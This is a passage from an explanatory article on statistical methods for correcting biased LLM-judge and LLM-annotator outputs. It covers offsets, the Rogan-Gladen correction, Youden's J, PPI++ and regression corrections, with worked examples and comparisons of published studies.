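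Subtracting the same offset from everyone's scores can't correct a disparity between groups. In the earlier example with errors of +0.2 for native speakers and −0.6 for second-language writers, the overall offset was +0.12. Subtracting it leaves errors of +0.08 and −0.72, so the false gap is still 0.8 points. Mozer derives the same result for experiments in which a model scores the outcome. If half of a group of pupils take a writing course that teaches a style the model overrates by 0.3 points, the course will seem 0.3 points more effective than it is, because a pooled offset cancels out when the researcher subtracts one half's average from the other's. Collecting more reference scores doesn't help, because the researcher would only measure the wrong offset more precisely. Each group needs its own offset, and enough reference answers to estimate it.

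An offset also applies only to the configuration it was measured with. In tests by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had an offset of −0.39 with the short prompt and −0.05 with the full one. A school that measured the offset with the short prompt and kept using that correction after switching to the full prompt would get scores 0.34 points too high.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts

When a judge marks answers as right or wrong, its results can be corrected using its sensitivity and specificity, and the correction still works when the share of right answers changes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

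Imagine that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it passes 720 of the right answers. Its specificity is 0.7, so it also passes 30 percent of the 200 wrong answers, which is 60. It reports an accuracy of 78 percent. In general, if θ is the true accuracy and p is the share of answers that the judge passes,

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

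Solving this equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.6, or 80 percent.

The same judge doesn't always report too low a figure. If the true accuracy is 50 percent, it passes 60 percent of the answers, because there are many more wrong answers to pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes direction at

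θ = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which for this judge is 75 percent. It makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse, so it compresses the differences between them.

A fixed offset therefore fails here. An evaluator who measured the offset on a set of answers, half of them correct, would find +10 points, and subtracting that from 78 percent would give 68 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 80 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right result for both models, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on each.

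The correction sometimes returns an impossible value. If this judge passed only 25 percent of a batch of answers, the formula would give (0.25 − 0.3) / 0.6, or −8 percent. This could be chance in a small batch, but in a large one it means the judge passes a smaller share of wrong answers than its measured specificity implies, so the evaluator needs new reference answers for that batch.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of replies. The researchers used a random 10 percent of the human votes to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, corrected its verdicts on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true win rate in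 95 to 99 percent of the trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models unless they differed greatly in quality.

### When the judge treats two models differently

Suppose the judge also grades a second model that is also right on 80 percent of the questions. The second model's wrong answers are more fluent than the first model's, and the judge passes half of them.

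| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy reported by the judge | 78% | 82% |
| Corrected with model 1's figures | 80% | 86.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own figures | 80% | 80% |

The judge's raw verdicts show a false gap of 4 points between the two models. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on model 1's answers widens the gap to 6.7 points. This shortcut is appealing because it avoids grading model 2's answers by hand.

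The false gap grows because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes wrong answers as often as right ones. The equation for p can also be written as

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

so if the judge treats two models alike, a true difference in accuracy appears in its verdicts as J times that difference. Dividing by J restores the true difference, but it also enlarges everything else in the verdicts, including random error and any difference in how the judge treats the models. With a J of 0.6, a false gap of 4 points becomes 6.7, and with a J of 0.1 it would become 40.

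Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that a borrowed calibration causes in a model's corrected accuracy:

error = (θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J.

Each difference is the model's own figure minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed figures. For model 2, this gives (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 6.7 points.

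The same error can occur when a judge grades two groups of pupils instead of the models in the table. If it passes a larger share of wrong answers from native speakers than from other pupils, because the native speakers' answers sound confident, its verdicts will contain a false gap between the groups. A correction based on all pupils together will widen that gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, all with confidence intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero is strong evidence against sharing one calibration. A difference that isn't clearly distinguishable from zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe, because two judges can have the same J with different sensitivities and specificities, and a small sample may miss a real difference. Checking also requires some graded answers from every model, so sharing a calibration saves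 less grading.

### Letting the data decide how much to trust the model

The simple offset relies on the model's outputs completely, and averaging the reference answers alone ignores them. *PPI++* (2023) describes a compromise. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the reference answers in the reference sample.
2. Average the model's or judge's outputs on the same items, and separately on all the items without reference answers.
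3. Subtract the first of these output averages from the second. The difference shows whether the reference sample happens to contain easier or harder items than the rest.
4. Multiply the difference by a number λ and add it to the result of step 1.

As a formula,

estimate = R̄ + λ × (M̄_rest − M̄_ref),

where R̄ is the average reference answer and M̄_rest and M̄_ref are the two averages of the outputs. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the reference answers, and with λ = 1 it is the simple offset correction. The best value is

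λ = slope × N / (N + n),

where n is the number of items with reference answers, N is the number without them, and the slope comes from regressing the reference answers on the outputs. The slope is close to zero when the outputs are of little use, so the estimate then falls back on the reference answers.

For the first judge, people graded 200 answers, and the judge alone graded another 2,000. The judge passed 78 percent of the 2,000 but only 76 percent of the 200, so the 200 probably include slightly too many wrong answers. People marked 79 percent of the 200 as right. The slope for this judge is about 0.56, which makes λ about 0.51. The corrected estimate is therefore 79 + 0.51 × 2 ≈ 80 percent. The simple offset would have added the full 2 points and given 81 percent.

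*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the outputs are biased. In practice, the evaluator estimates λ from the same reference sample, so the estimate is only approximately unbiased when the sample is small. The sample must also be random. If people graded only the hardest answers, step 3 would correct for part of the difference at best.

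Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods. They prove that in large samples the simple offset is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
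|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.4 points |
| Simple offset | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

Even with 2,000 extra verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the 200 human grades it depends on. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited answers, the correction beats human grades alone only if J is above 0.71, which means that both figures must exceed 85 percent. Even then, it helps mainly when the true accuracy is near 50 percent. A judge with 90 percent for both is useful if the true accuracy is between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

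PPI++ gains more than this, but there is a limit. Compared with using the reference answers alone, it multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² × N / (N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between outputs and reference answers. Even with an endless supply of unscored essays, the models in Sunkavalli's comparison, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, would add only as much precision as 28 to 46 percent more human scores.

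The gain nearly disappears where models predict people's preferences poorly. In one benchmark of human preferences, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that PPI++ saved about 2.7 percent of the labels with 100 labels and 2.5 percent with 400. On the same benchmark, the simple offset had more than three times the squared error of the human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found only a marginal improvement from PPI++ on 5,360 preference comparisons.

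PPI++ needs reference answers for the model under evaluation. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator reuses another model's reference answers instead, λ must equal 1/J to remove the bias. The formula then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction and is just as sensitive to a poor judge.

### Two models on a biology exam

Fiedler tested the methods with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. A judge saw each question and a model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option. A random third of the questions served as the reference sample.

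In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen. The table shows what the methods made of the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
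| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge failed a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1 percent of Qwen's, so the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives roughly −33, so the shared correction made the error much larger, and the resulting interval still excluded zero. On Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09 and its interval included zero, so calibrating on each model separately produced an interval too wide to be useful.

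PPI++ got the sign right, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. Fiedler cites this as a reason to doubt every method when the judge is so poor. The published figures suggest that the main cause was the draw of questions for the reference sample, which happened to favour Gemma. The sensitivities and specificities imply that Gemma answered 193 of the sample's 239 questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 points on the remaining questions. PPI++ relies mostly on the reference sample when the judge is this poor. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to nearly the same estimate, +13.7, as one would expect if the draw was mainly responsible. An evaluator who scored these 239 questions with the answer key would also have overestimated Gemma's lead.

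A shared correction can be wrong even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. On the mathematics questions, that interval included zero for both judges, and the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 points behind with the other judge, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that contained the true value.

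Fiedler also tested law and engineering, which brings the total to eight comparisons across the two judges. The intervals from the raw verdicts and from the shared correction each contained the true difference in two of the eight, while those from PPI++, with the same total number of graded answers, contained it in seven. The comparisons aren't independent, because both judges graded the same answers, but the gap between PPI++ and the other two methods is large. One of the raw verdicts' two successes was luck, because in law Mistral Large overrated both models by about the same amount. The errors cancelled and left a difference of +2.5 points, close to the true +2.6.

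### Correcting a regression

Ludwig and colleagues extend the offset to regressions, where a single number can't represent the bias. When the model's labels are the outcome, the bias is the λ from the section on groups, the slope from regressing the signed errors on the explanatory variables. (It has nothing to do with the λ in PPI++.) The researcher can estimate it on the reference sample and subtract it from β, the coefficient that the model's labels give:

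corrected β = β − λ.

The equation in the paper has a plus sign where there should be a minus. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines the error as the model's label minus the reference label, and its instructions are to run two regressions and subtract. In the earlier example of a false 8-point difference in toxic comments, adding λ = 0.08 instead of subtracting it would double the false difference to 16 points rather than reduce it to zero. A researcher can catch this kind of mistake by also running the regression on the reference answers alone, since the corrected coefficient should match that regression's coefficient apart from chance variation.

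With two groups, subtracting λ amounts to giving each group its own offset. The regression form also handles explanatory variables such as a politician's ideology score. The confidence interval has to allow for chance in both regressions. Ludwig and colleagues suggest bootstrapping by resampling the reference sample and the other items separately.

The correction is worth making only if it is more precise than the regression on the reference sample alone. For a comparison of two groups, a simplified version of their condition is

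(variance of outputs) / N + (variance of errors) / n < (variance of reference answers) / n.

If N is very large, the first term vanishes and the errors only have to vary less than the reference answers do. This is harder with rare labels. If 5 percent of bills concern health, the reference labels have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. A model that mislabels 2 percent of the bills has an error variance of about 0.02, and the correction cuts the variance of the result by more than half. A model that mislabels 6 percent has an error variance of about 0.06, so using it gives a less precise result than the reference labels alone, even though it is 94 percent accurate. Multiplying the model's contribution by a well-chosen factor, as PPI++ does, avoids most of this loss.

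Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on their set of bills from the US Congress, for which trained annotators had already recorded the policy area. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them and estimated how policy area related to facts about the sponsor or the bill. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The uncorrected coefficients were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were nearly unbiased and had 95 percent intervals that contained the target about 95 percent of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels. In every combination, the corrected coefficients also had a smaller average squared error than those estimated from the 250 human labels alone.

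This is strong evidence that the correction removes bias. The gain in precision may be smaller on new texts, because the bills and their human labels have been public for years and the models could have learned some of them in training.

Correction also reduces what researchers can gain from trying many prompts and models, because the corrected results all estimate the same quantity. These estimates still differ by chance, so researchers can gain something by picking the most convenient one.

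### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues, whose 2,361 hypotheses about labelled texts appeared in the section on prompts, tested whether human labels could prevent the wrong conclusions that they had found. Their 21 remedies combine three choices:

- **Which texts people label.** They can be a random sample, the texts on which the model reports the least confidence, or texts on which a second program predicts that the model is wrong.
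- **How the analysis uses the human labels.** It can use them alone, let them replace the model's labels where they exist, or combine both kinds in a statistical correction.
- **Which model labels the rest.** It can be a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that agrees best with the human labels.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little to correct the results. Analyses of the mixed labels found a difference in 30 to 38 percent of the cases where none existed, though a test at the usual significance level should do so in only 5 percent. This happens because, if people label 100 of 5,000 texts, the model's bias remains in the other 4,900, and the large number of texts makes that bias statistically significant.

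With 100 human labels alone, the rate of false differences was about 10 percent. Among the statistical corrections, confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning reduced the rate considerably. The paper's headline claim that 100 human labels prevent false differences better than 100,000 model labels is therefore true when the model labels are uncorrected, but not when the best correction is applied.

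The corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections, because a method that reports a difference in a third of the cases where there is none will also report many real differences, partly because of its bias. Once the bias is removed, the result is about as uncertain as one from a small human sample, and many real differences are too small to detect with 100 labels.

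The corrections also did badly in a more informative comparison, against human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels, an analysis using only those labels gave the fewest missed or reversed differences for any given rate of false differences. Its overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20 percent, compared with 31 to 50 percent for the models without correction.

The other two choices mattered less. How texts were selected for human labelling made little difference. Picking the model that agreed best with the human labels lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Model labels did help when there were very few human labels, because a strong model's labels then carried more information than the human sample.

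### Why the evidence on efficiency conflicts

Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected model labels always outperformed the human sample alone. Baumann and colleagues found that the human sample did better on average, but both results can be right.

One difference is the share of texts with human labels. It was 5 percent in the simulations with bills, while Baumann and colleagues included tasks in which it was as high as 70 percent. The formula for PPI++ shows how much this matters. These are the largest reductions in variance that it allows, compared with human labels alone:

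| Correlation between model and human labels | 5% of texts have human labels | 70% have human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 24% |

Once people have labelled most of a dataset, a model's labels add little. The correlation between model and human labels also varies by task. A bill's policy area is fairly clear, whereas the 37 tasks included political ideology and the framing of tweets, on which the models did poorly.

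The two studies also measured success differently. Ludwig and colleagues measured squared error, which falls in proportion to the variance, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions, which change less as the variance falls. For example, if human labels alone give a 50 percent chance of detecting some difference, reducing the variance by 34 percent raises that chance to only about 68 percent.

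The efficiency proofs by Chen and colleagues don't establish how well the correction works on small samples. They assume the best λ, which an evaluator with 100 labels can estimate only roughly. They also show only that the correction will be no worse than human labels alone in the long run, which doesn't mean it will be noticeably better. Not all corrections use λ to adjust how much they rely on the model.

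A pilot of about 100 reference answers is enough to roughly estimate the correlation between the model's outputs and the reference answers, and the formula then gives the likely gain from the correction. With 250 reference answers among 5,000 items, a correlation of 0.8 makes the corrected result about as precise as 640 reference answers would be alone. A correlation of 0.3 makes it equivalent to about 273, so the evaluator might as well collect another 23 and skip the correction. In a study of a disparity, the evaluator has to do the calculation within each group, because the model's outputs can correlate strongly with the reference answers in one group and weakly in another.

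The evaluator should choose the correction method before seeing the results. If the model's average output on the reference sample differs from its average on the remaining items by more than chance would explain, the sample probably wasn't random or the configuration changed between the two runs. The evaluator can't rely on any of these corrections until they know which happened.
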